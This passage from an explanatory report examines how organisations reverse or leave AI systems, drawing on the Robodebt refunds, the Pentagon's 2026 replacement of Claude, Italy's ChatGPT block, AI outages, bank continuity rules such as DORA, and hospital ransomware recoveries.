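The scheme lasted a little over four years, and repairing the damage will take about twice as long. The two settlements add A$660.5 million to the cost of the refunds, or 88 cents for each dollar the government took and had to return, not counting the wages of the staff who searched the files. AAP, an Australian news agency, puts the scheme's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That matches the sum of the settlements and the A$1.763 billion in withdrawn debts, most of which is money the government was never entitled to rather than a cost of reversal.

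### What the refunds could not repair

Beach refers to many documented cases in which a death was connected to a Robodebt demand, and the second settlement lets people who were close to those who died claim for resulting psychiatric illness. According to an AAP report, the Royal Commission found that by July 2017 the responsible minister knew of at least two suicides in which the family had identified the scheme's impact as a factor, and the scheme continued for more than two years after that.

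Living claimants can receive up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for certain other harms, such as distress after a financial loss. These payments are compensation, but they do not meet the R2 standard of an accepted equivalent. Beach wrote that no sum of money could be adequate for the suffering. Many people told the court in 2021 of their shame at being branded "welfare cheats." A letter cancelling the debt establishes that the accusation was wrong, but only after they have lived with it for years.

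Some of this residual loss was avoidable even after the scheme began. Until the agency collects a debt, it can correct a mistake by changing a record and writing a letter. After collection, it must also find the person and return the money, and by then the person may have missed a rent payment. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency generally stop pursuing a debt while someone disputes it. It also recommended giving people a clear way to challenge automated decisions and letting independent experts examine the rules behind them. Pausing collection during disputes would have kept more of the harm reversible, although people would still have had the shock of receiving the demand.

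### Correcting the past and doing without the system

Reversing an AI system's outputs takes more work the more decisions the system has made, and it depends on records that show which decisions were wrong and whom they affected. Withdrawing from AI depends instead on having people or another process that can do the work from then on.

Robodebt was easy to abandon partly because nothing urgent depended on it. Benefits went out as usual when the averaging stopped, and the government lost only money it should not have been collecting. The agency still had staff who had carried out income reviews, and it used them to sort the debts.

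By contrast, the claims office could have complete records and be able to repay every wrongly refused claim, but still be unable to process next week's claims without the system. An agent that saves a copy of every file before editing it gives its users the same false reassurance, because they can undo any edit but may no longer know how to do the agent's work.

The two reversals can also need the same people. Suppose the claims system refused a fifth of all claims over two years, and reviewing a refusal takes a handler as long as deciding the original claim. Forty handlers used to do this work, so two years of claims would have taken them 80 handler-years, and reviewing the refusals would take 16. The ten handlers who remain would need about 19 months, during which they could handle neither new claims nor complaints. An office that has lost its ability to work without AI may therefore also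 have lost much of its ability to correct the AI's mistakes, unless it trusts another AI system to do the checking.

An organisation can also stop using a system without correcting its past outputs. It has less incentive to repair old decisions than to stop making bad ones, because the old ones mostly harm other people. Robodebt's refunds cover only debts raised from 1 July 2015, when the scheme began, although officials had used averaging as a last resort for years before that. Manthorpe recommended that Services Australia cancel any part of an older debt that relied solely on averaging, but only if the person asked for a review. People who did not know how the government had calculated their debt would have had little reason to ask.

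## The Pentagon's removal of Claude: how easily one AI model replaces another

An organisation that relies on an AI model may find it unusually easy to switch to another. Competing models all take instructions in plain language, the best ones are close in ability, and customers usually rent access instead of owning the machines. But organisations also build prompts, automated workflows and habits around a particular model, and much of this does not carry over to a replacement. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) provided a test of both arguments in 2026, when it had to remove Anthropic's Claude models from its networks during a war.

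### The case for an easy switch

Someone who switches from Claude to OpenAI's ChatGPT can type the same question into a different box, whereas a typist who switched keyboard layouts had to relearn where the letters were. Software also exchanges text with a model, so a developer can often switch a program to another model by changing a few settings. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the data company that hosted Claude inside military networks, says it is "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones."

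A customer also loses little by leaving if the rivals are about as good. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that the leading model changes every month and maybe every week. If he is right, a customer who has to leave today's best model can expect to find an equally good one soon.

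Finally, the military has no equipment to write off when it changes models, because it mostly rents its commercial AI, as Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. They consider this a weakness because it gives the military little control over the models and little ability to oversee them. Renting also makes it easy for the supplier to leave. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, the Pentagon's flagship programme for using AI in targeting and intelligence, after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir took over the contract.

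### What does not carry over

Two models can apply the same plain-language instruction differently. Suppose the claims office told its model to refuse claims for "gradual" water damage, and spent months adjusting the wording until the results matched its policy. It then tries a second model on 1,000 old claims, and its decisions match the first model's on 97% of them. The other 30 claimants would get a different answer, and a handler would have to work out which model was right in each case.

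Agents are harder to move to a new model than single prompts, because each step of their work depends on the steps before it. If a replacement model produces output the next step can use 98% of the time at each step, and failures are unrelated, a ten-step workflow succeeds only about 82% of the time. Someone then has to find the weak steps and rewrite them.

A replacement on a classified network must also pass security reviews before anyone can use it. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

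Staff habits are the least visible obstacle to replacing a model. People who use a model for months learn which prompts it handles badly and which answers they need to check. Kahn worries that after a switch they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. More errors could then get through even if the new model makes no more of them than Claude did, and an office would not discover this drop in performance by comparing the two models' test scores.

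### Seven months under orders

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose and would not accept limits set by a supplier.

According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), Claude was the only model available on the Pentagon's classified systems in mid-February, and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael later described a "whoa moment" among Pentagon leaders when they saw how dependent they might be on one supplier.

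On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply-chain risk." This label, which the government normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries, bars military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

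Sources differ on when the designation became official. A Reuters report in Air Force Times dates it to 3 March. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that Anthropic received a notice on 4 March and the Pentagon announced the designation the next day.

The order came on the eve of a war with Iran, in which the military used Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining intelligence data and recommending targets, which grew out of Project Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that commanders used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. The Pentagon kept using the model while it looked for a replacement.

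In the timetable below, the 17 March entry comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the 1 May entry from Kane and Chaudhry, and the 8 June entry from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The last entry is from 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean news item that relays a BBC report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the order |
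|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | None |
| 3–5 March | The supply-chain designation becomes official | Under a week |
| 17 March | The Pentagon's AI chief says it will take more than a month to start moving operations in Iran off Claude | 18 days |
| 1 May | The Pentagon expands the list of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight | 9 weeks |
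| 8 June | The Pentagon is still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements | Over 3 months |
| End of August | The six-month limit passes | 6 months |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90% of the work has moved | 6½ months |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude | Just over 7 months |

The Pentagon missed its deadline by about five weeks, although 정 puts the delay at about two months. The reason given is that Claude was built into several systems.

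### Rebuilding Maven

Maven contained many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for the report in Air Force Times. One of them said Palantir would have to substitute another model and rebuild parts of its software. This account is compatible with the claim that models are simple to swap, because installing a new model on the network may take minutes, but Maven also had to give useful results with it.

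Kahn told Scientific American that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent acting freely. Claude sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places, and it could not fire a weapon or trigger any other physical action. Much of that software could presumably keep working without it. But some developers who had built agents to sift large amounts of data told Reuters they would lose those agents in the move. An organisation whose agents run a whole process, such as the claims office, would have more to rebuild.

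Accounts conflict on when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago." That fits the testing Tech Times reported in June if Maven switched early in the summer or before other classified systems. But on 26 October Toh and Mullins wrote that it was "far from clear" that the military had stopped relying on Anthropic's technology. They cited media reports that it was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. 정 lists Maven among the systems that contained Claude but doesn't say when it changed.

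Michael's account is probably closer to the truth, because the two news reports that Toh and Mullins link to as evidence of the struggle date from March. But Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and publicly called its chief executive "a liar," so he had strong reason to present the switch as a success.

### Staff who waited

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Others considered removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

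These people disliked losing a tool they thought was better. Waiting also made some economic sense, for the same reason that Henry's planner delays the road. Suppose it costs an office 100 to move its workflows to another model and another 100 to move them back. There is an even chance that the government will reinstate Claude, and the office would switch back if it did. Moving at once then costs 150 on average. Waiting costs 50 on average, because half the time the office never has to move. The office should wait unless the delay itself costs more than 100.

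Staff who kept creating workflows in Claude, however, were making the switch harder, since each new workflow was one more thing to move. They also had to wait a long time for an answer from the courts. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in late August a federal district judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless." But the government had designated the company under two laws, and the second case went to an appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

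Former officials were still asking the appeals court to reconsider in late October, when the Pentagon had already moved nearly everything off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). If Anthropic eventually wins, the Pentagon will be free to use Claude again, but it will have to pay for a second switch.

### Forecasts and outcome

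Before the order, Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) cited sources who expected the military to need three months or longer to regain a tool as powerful as Claude on its classified networks. Their estimate was about right. The Pentagon cleared more suppliers for its most highly classified networks after nine weeks, but was still testing replacements for Claude after fourteen. The sources had assumed the military would go without such a tool until then, but the phase-out largely avoided that gap by leaving Claude in place.

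The longest forecast came from Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, who told Reuters that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon finished the entire switch in just over seven months.

It may have done so partly by testing less. The Pentagon's AI strategy, released in January, had set up a board that could waive testing and contracting requirements not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry do not say whether the board used this power for Claude's replacements, but they do say that the Pentagon went from one cleared supplier to eight without a matching increase in the staff, infrastructure and legal capacity needed to evaluate them. If the reviewers skipped work to meet the deadline, the switch will later lead to errors that more testing would have caught.

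Seven months is therefore a doubtful guide for other organisations. A private company does not usually need a security clearance for a new model, and few companies have to change models during a war. On the other hand, few companies can relax the rules they are certified under, and few are such attractive customers. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. By mid-March the government was starting to use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud service, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*.

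The financial cost is harder to judge than the time. Saunders called it "substantial" and said the change would also reduce productivity, but the Reuters report gives no figure for either.

### Better models, or newer ones

Michael said in September that the transition had "been great." He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much more than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. But an IT contractor had told Reuters in March that Claude was "the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

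Both could have been right when they spoke, since AI models can improve a lot in six months. Michael was comparing recent versions of ChatGPT with a model that the Pentagon had been trying to remove since the spring. Some of the improvement he described may have come from general progress in AI, and newer versions of Claude might have brought it too. His remarks support the argument that a customer who leaves a leading model soon finds another of similar quality. But they are second-hand impressions, and a proper comparison would run the old and new models on the same military tasks.

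Another official was less positive, telling Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified AI work, where users could not build agents or connect a model to their email. Claude was never on that portal, so the twelvefold gap does not measure what the military lost by removing it. The gap does suggest that the tools and permissions around a model can matter more to its users than which model it is.

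The Pentagon also changed suppliers to escape Anthropic's restrictions, but it is unclear how far it succeeded. O'Brien and Toropin report that OpenAI sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and later had to amend its agreement. Toh and Mullins say only that the new deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models.

### How often companies switch

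Companies rarely changed suppliers in 2025, even though they could. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders for its mid-2025 report on the market for language models. In the previous year, 11% had switched suppliers, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had changed nothing.

The first figure could mean that companies were locked in or just that they were content, since the survey does not show whether they would have left if switching had taken no money or effort. The second figure shows that replacing a model was already routine, at least within one supplier's range. Such an upgrade can also disrupt carefully tuned prompts, but the contract and the security approval usually stay in place.

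Market shares moved much faster than one would expect from the 11%. By Menlo's estimate, OpenAI's share of the business market halved from 50% to 25% between late 2023 and mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose to 32%. Shares can shift this way without much switching if companies keep the same supplier for existing projects and choose a different one for new projects. A growing market can therefore look highly competitive even if each finished system stays with the model its developers first chose.

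Using several models is common too. Andreessen Horowitz, another investment firm, surveyed 100 technology chiefs in 2025 and found that 37% of their companies used at least five models, up from 29% a year earlier. It also found that switching was becoming harder as companies built agents, because they had put so much work into the instructions and safeguards for one model that they hesitated to redo it for another. This suggests that switching was easier when most people used AI as a chatbot.

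The 2026 evidence comes mainly from military contractors, whom the Pentagon ordered to report their reliance on Anthropic and begin winding it down. Capital Brief reported that several defence technology companies dropped Claude soon after the blacklisting. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft and weapons maker, expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models for any part of its work. Lockheed made this prediction in the first week and had an interest in reassuring its main customer. But its position did differ from that of the Pentagon, which had only one model on its classified networks and had to get others approved before it could switch.

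### Several models, and still AI

The Pentagon has since adopted something closer to Lockheed's approach. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, no matter which company made it. On 31 August ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, and an official told Vincent that the aim was to prevent "AI vendor lock." Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT first needed months of security testing, even though it was approved only for unclassified work.

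Having several approved models should make the next switch faster, because the approvals will already be in place. But to make sure a workflow written for ChatGPT also runs properly on Gemini, someone has to test it on both and keep both versions up to date, as a good exit plan would require. An organisation can also keep its own copy of a model that the developer has published for anyone to run, so that no supplier can take it away.

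The Pentagon may get regular practice at switching models, because the January strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models (the most capable available) within 30 days of release. Frequent changes could discourage staff from building too much around any one model. But they also leave staff very little time to learn how each new model fails, knowledge that Kahn expects them to lose in a switch.

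The Pentagon's choice of models does not extend to Maven, the platform that uses them. Toh and Mullins point out that the military and its allies license Maven from Palantir, which owns it even though taxpayers funded its development. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems that the military used for analysing data. Switching the model inside Maven changed none of this. Replacing Maven itself would mean moving the data and the users as well as the prompts, and the Pentagon might no longer have the older systems to fall back on.

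The Pentagon switched AI suppliers, so the episode provides little evidence about how easily it could stop using AI. It came closest to stopping in March, when some staff who had used Claude to search large datasets went back to doing it by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel. They still knew how, unsurprisingly, since Anthropic had gained access to classified networks only in late 2024. The official who described this to Reuters called the shift wasteful but did not say how much longer the work took. The episode also does not show whether analysts could have chosen 1,000 targets in a day without AI, because the Pentagon kept Claude running in Maven until another model could take over.

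## Losing access overnight: Italy's ChatGPT block and the recovery rules for banks

The Pentagon had six months' notice to replace Claude and kept the model running in the meantime. Many organisations that lose an AI service get no notice. Italian users lost ChatGPT over a weekend in 2023, and since 2025 outages have regularly interrupted the major AI services for hours at a time. Rules for sudden interruptions already require banks to decide in advance how long each service may be down and how they would leave a supplier. But these rules suit a short outage or a switch to another supplier better than a permanent withdrawal from AI.

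### Italy's block in 2023

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT, which began the next day. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Access returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

ChatGPT was four months old and mostly answered questions when Italy blocked it, whereas today's agents carry out whole tasks. But the block is still a useful natural experiment because it cut off one country while its neighbours kept access.

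Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 software developers in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. They used public records from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They measured how each group's output changed from the week before the block to the week after, then subtracted the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy. This cancels out anything that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

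The main measure was whether a developer published a release, meaning a finished version of a program that others can install. On the first two working days of the block, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile were 1.2 percentage points less likely to publish one on a given day. The average chance was 2.4%, so releases fell by about half. Over the next three working days there was no significant difference.

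The estimated fall of one half is very uncertain, as the study's margin of error covers anything from about 10% to 90%. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and developers who listed no organisation showed no clear effect.

Many Italians looked for ways round the block. On the first working day, searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by about 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that developers probably lost time restoring their access and then worked as before. If so, they recovered because they got ChatGPT back, which doesn't show how well they could work without it.

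### A larger study with a different result

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) supersedes the first paper and covers more than 36,000 developers. It adds Spain to the comparison, examines four working days on each side of the block, and uses broader measures of output. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in output overall, although Italian developers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other requests).

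The results differed by experience, measured by the age of a developer's GitHub account. Developers who had joined in 2017 or later became more productive without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points (the average was 23%), and their chance of having a code change accepted rose by 1.2 points (the average was under 3%). Developers with older accounts produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues, though the drop in closed issues was only weakly significant.

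Newer developers may have gained from the block because ChatGPT was often wrong. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were incorrect, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Less experienced developers may have spent longer finding and fixing such mistakes. ChatGPT may also have distracted them. The gain shrank after two days, and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study covered a short period. Today's models write much better code, so a similar block would be less likely to help anyone.

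Neither study measured a full withdrawal from AI. Developers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, as well as rival chatbots.

### Outages since 2025

Short interruptions to AI services are now routine. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. It includes 709 disruptions that lasted between an hour and a day and affected developers using models from 17 companies. Anthropic had 303 of them, totalling 838 hours, and OpenAI had 175, totalling 887 hours. If neither company's disruptions overlapped, Anthropic and OpenAI each had one in progress about 5% of the time. A typical customer lost access for less time than that, since a disruption may affect only one product or cause only some requests to fail.

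Wu measured the effects by looking at automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when someone releases a new trading program and what trades it makes. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, about a third fewer traders than usual released a new program. Releases were also a third lower two days later, probably because the outage had delayed earlier stages of the work. By the third day, they were back to normal or slightly above it.

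Programs already running mostly kept trading. Arbitrage, which exploits price differences between markets, continued at 99% of its usual rate. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral fell during outages, but Wu could not establish why.

The difference matters for any organisation planning a fallback. A company that uses AI to write software can often wait out an outage because the finished software runs without the model, but a claims office that sends every claim to an AI system stops making decisions as soon as the system goes down.

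A longer interruption began on 12 June 2026, when a US export-control directive suspended all access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used the model in the three days between its release and the suspension. Within a day of losing access, they had switched to other models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. The share of their code changes accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, but the difference was not significant. The developers also proposed about as many changes during the suspension as before the release.

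This supplier switch was unusually easy because most of the developers kept the same supplier, and the developers had had only three days to get used to Fable 5. The measure of success was also easy to meet, because in a sample of the changes, developers had approved 95% of their own work.

Doing without any language model is harder. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten frequent users in South Korea who were asked to work without one for four days. They put tasks off, accepted lower-quality writing and underestimated how long their work would take. Some avoided asking colleagues for help because they did not want to be a burden. One junior developer said he could not "even catch a bug."

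The study is small, and most of the participants were students. It may also understate how much trouble an outage would cause a bank, which can't choose the timing. Participants could stay out of the study in a busy week, and one said she would have done so if she had had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

### How planners set a recovery time

Business continuity planning means deciding in advance how an organisation will keep working through a disruption. It begins with a business impact analysis, in which managers list the organisation's activities and, for each one, the people and systems it depends on and the harm that would build up if it stopped.

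Planners then set a maximum tolerable period of disruption, after which the harm would become unacceptable. They also set a shorter recovery time objective, which is the longest a service may be down before the organisation must restore it. The difference leaves a margin in case the recovery goes badly.

A separate figure, the recovery point objective, is the most recent data the organisation can accept losing, also expressed as a length of time. An organisation with a recovery point objective of 15 minutes must save its data at least every 15 minutes.

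Suppose a bank's software holds 6,000 suspicious payments a day, and an outside supplier's AI service decides which to release. A hundred analysts used to make these decisions, each handling 60 payments a day. The bank has kept 20 of them, who now check samples of the AI's decisions.

The impact analysis shows that customers will start complaining after four hours without decisions. After a day, house purchases will fall through and wages will arrive late. The bank therefore sets a maximum tolerable period of 24 hours, a recovery time objective of four hours and a recovery point objective of 15 minutes. It then has to check whether any fallback could meet these limits. The times below are illustrative.

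| Fallback | Time until it starts | Share of the daily work it can do | Meets the four-hour objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model, already approved and tested | 1 hour | 100% | Yes |
| Second model, not yet tested | 3 months | 100% | No |
| 20 retained analysts | 2 hours | 20% | Only for the most urgent payments |
| 80 rehired analysts | 6 months | 80% | No |

The retained analysts can start quickly, but they decide only 1,200 payments a day, so the queue grows by 4,800 a day. They can keep the most urgent payments moving for a day if someone has identified those payments in advance. If lack of practice has halved their speed, they can decide only 600 a day.

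If the bank had to rehire the other 80, it would have a queue of about 860,000 payments by the time they started. Even then, the queue would never shrink, because the full team of 100 could decide only 6,000 payments a day, the same number that arrive. The bank would have to reject most held payments or release them unchecked and accept more fraud. A continuity plan that lists a single recovery time for "manual processing" leaves out how much longer recovery would take if the bank had to hire analysts rather than call in those it already employs.

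### What the EU requires of banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers the digital services they buy, which would include access to an AI model. Firms must analyse the impact of disruptions, set recovery time and recovery point objectives, and test their continuity plans at least once a year. A firm remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations even when a supplier does the work.

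DORA also requires an exit plan for any supplier whose service supports a critical or important function. The plan must cover the supplier failing or its service getting worse. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming the service its clients receive.

Exit plans must be comprehensive, documented, sufficiently tested and periodically reviewed. Codekeeper's *What you need to build for your DORA Article 28 exit strategy*, a guide from a company that sells services in this area, points out that three of these four requirements describe paperwork. The detailed standards in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2024) add that a plan must be realistic, with a timetable that fits the contract's terms for ending the service. If the supplier can leave at 30 days' notice, a plan that allows three months to test another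 model is too slow.

Before signing a contract for an important function, a firm must also consider concentration risk, including whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies heavily on that supplier or others closely connected to it. It must weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives and consider the risks of long subcontracting chains. For an AI service, this should include finding out whose cloud the model runs on.

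The main weakness of DORA's exit rules for AI is that they do not specifically require a bank to keep analysts who can do the work without it. DORA requires firms to plan to move a service to another supplier or bring it in-house. The example bank could satisfy this by switching suppliers, either to a rival's model or to an open model running on its own computers.

### Impact tolerances and stressed exit in the UK

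UK regulators have comparable expectations on exit planning and continuity, as Kiteworks' *Developing DORA-Compliant Exit Strategies for Banks* notes. A UK bank must identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption it could tolerate. The tolerance must include a length of time, so it resembles the maximum tolerable period of disruption. Since the end of March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

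An impact tolerance applies to the service that customers receive, not the technology behind it, so it suits AI better than a target for restoring a particular system. The example bank could stay within its tolerance while the AI service was down by having analysts decide on the urgent payments, but it would have to show that it had enough analysts.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, also expects them to plan for a "stressed exit", which means leaving an important supplier after it has failed or become insolvent and may be unable to help with the move. A government order can cut off access just as abruptly while the supplier is still in business, as Italy's block and the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Banks should therefore include such orders in their exit scenarios for AI.

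### Supervisors turn to AI suppliers

In an April 2025 paper on AI in the financial system, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that reliance on a small number of AI suppliers could create risks to the whole system, especially if firms could not move quickly to alternatives. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, also identified this dependence as a vulnerability in an October 2025 report on AI.

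DORA lets European supervisors directly oversee the most important technology suppliers. Their first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The supervisors can therefore examine much of the infrastructure that AI models run on, but a bank that buys a model directly from its developer may rely on a company outside this oversight.

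The UK has had similar powers since January 2025. A year later, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the government for not designating any suppliers under them. It also called for AI-specific stress tests. Such a test could show what would happen if many banks lost the same model on the same day, which no bank can find out from its own exit plan.

### When rival models fail together

A second model is a good fallback only if it keeps working when the first one fails. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Walker (2026) observed in *Widespread AI outage underway* that individual outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once. A bank that used one of these models and kept another as its fallback might have lost both.

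OpenAI attributed its first outage that day to a routing error that lasted about half an hour, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners," according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). That suggests the Memphis failure affected other companies, but no one has confirmed that the three outages had a common cause. They could have been a coincidence or the result of an unseen shared dependency, as CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes.

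Running two models on the same cloud can remove much of the benefit of having a second one. Suppose each model is down 5% of the time, or 438 hours a year. If their outages are unrelated, they will be down together for about 22 hours a year. Wu found that problems at an upstream cloud provider caused 27% of the disruptions for which AI companies gave a cause. If the two models share a cloud, and 27% of each one's downtime comes from cloud failures that affect both, they will be down together for at least 118 hours a year.

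This is a worst case, since a cloud failure often affects only some customers. The 27% is also uncertain, because 95% of the companies' status reports gave no cause. To find out whether its two models share a weak point, a bank will therefore have to ask the suppliers, ideally before signing the contracts. It can also test the fallback by switching off its access to the first supplier's whole cloud rather than just the model.

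### When the service does not come back

A continuity plan assumes that the service will return, so the bank could also record, beside each recovery time objective, how long it would need to return to full service without AI. In the example, the recovery time objective is four hours, but returning to full service without AI would take at least six months.

The metrics also fit poorly when an AI system keeps running but makes bad decisions. The claims office's system wrongly refused water-damage claims for two years without an outage, so a plan that started only when the system went down would never have been used. Saving data every 15 minutes would not have helped either, because each new copy would have preserved the wrong refusals. The last sound records would have been from two years earlier, before the office started using the system.

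A bank can address this with a rule for when to stop the system. For example, it might suspend the AI service if the analysts' samples show that the service has wrongly blocked more than 2% of payments. But managers will hesitate to enforce such a rule if they know the fallback can do only a fifth of the work.

### What hospitals lose when they return to paper

Hospitals provide some of the best measurements of a manual fallback, because ransomware attacks have forced many of them to work without computers. In these attacks, criminals make an organisation's data and systems unusable and demand payment to restore them.

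*When all computers shut down* describes an attack that disabled every computer system at a large teaching hospital. In the first week, surgery, emergency visits and occupied beds fell sharply, while births, heart catheterisations and outpatient visits did not fall. Activity began to recover in the second week and rose further as the hospital restored its patient records, laboratory system and stored scans. An average for the whole hospital would hide these differences, so a recovery plan needs separate estimates for each activity.

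The losses can be smaller. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) examined a 2017 attack on hospitals in England's National Health Service. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day that week, and 4% fewer emergency patients. Activity across all NHS hospital groups did not change significantly.

Patients turned away from one hospital may go to another, which moves some of the burden to hospitals that were never attacked. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review, cites a study of cardiac arrests treated at hospitals near one that had been attacked. The share of patients who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. One survivor among 22 patients would give that rate, so the figure may be based on very few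 cases. But it suggests that a hospital can stay within its own limits by passing harm it doesn't measure on to others. If many banks lost the same AI service at once, their customers might have no unaffected bank to turn to.

Staff who have always worked with computers may also struggle without them. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* cites a survey of trainee surgeons at a trauma centre after an attack that affected them for two months. Trainees who were competent with the digital systems found the manual ones difficult, and senior surgeons had to make an extra effort to teach them. The hospital could recover this way because some of its staff still knew the older methods. The Finnish accountants, by contrast, had to turn to regulations and courses.

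An AI outage might cause less disruption than the hospitals faced, because they lost far more than one service. But it might also cause more, because the hospitals' doctors could still diagnose and operate, whereas an organisation that has handed its decisions to AI would lose the judgment it depends on as well.

The example bank could find out how much of that judgment remains by having its 20 analysts decide live payments without AI for one day a month. This would take 240 working days a year, about one full-time employee's time. The test would also show whether each analyst can still decide 60 payments a day, as the 20% in the bank's plan assumes.

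## Klarna and Ford: bringing people back after automation

The example bank would need six months to rehire 80 analysts, assuming it could find them. The Swedish payments firm Klarna and the carmaker Ford have both gone back to recruiting people after relying on AI, though they kept their AI systems. Klarna recruited a new kind of on-demand agent, and Ford spent about three years rebuilding expertise that it may have lost before it turned to AI. News reports often describe both companies as rehiring workers whom AI had replaced, which is not quite accurate for either.

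### Klarna's assistant and the work of 700 agents

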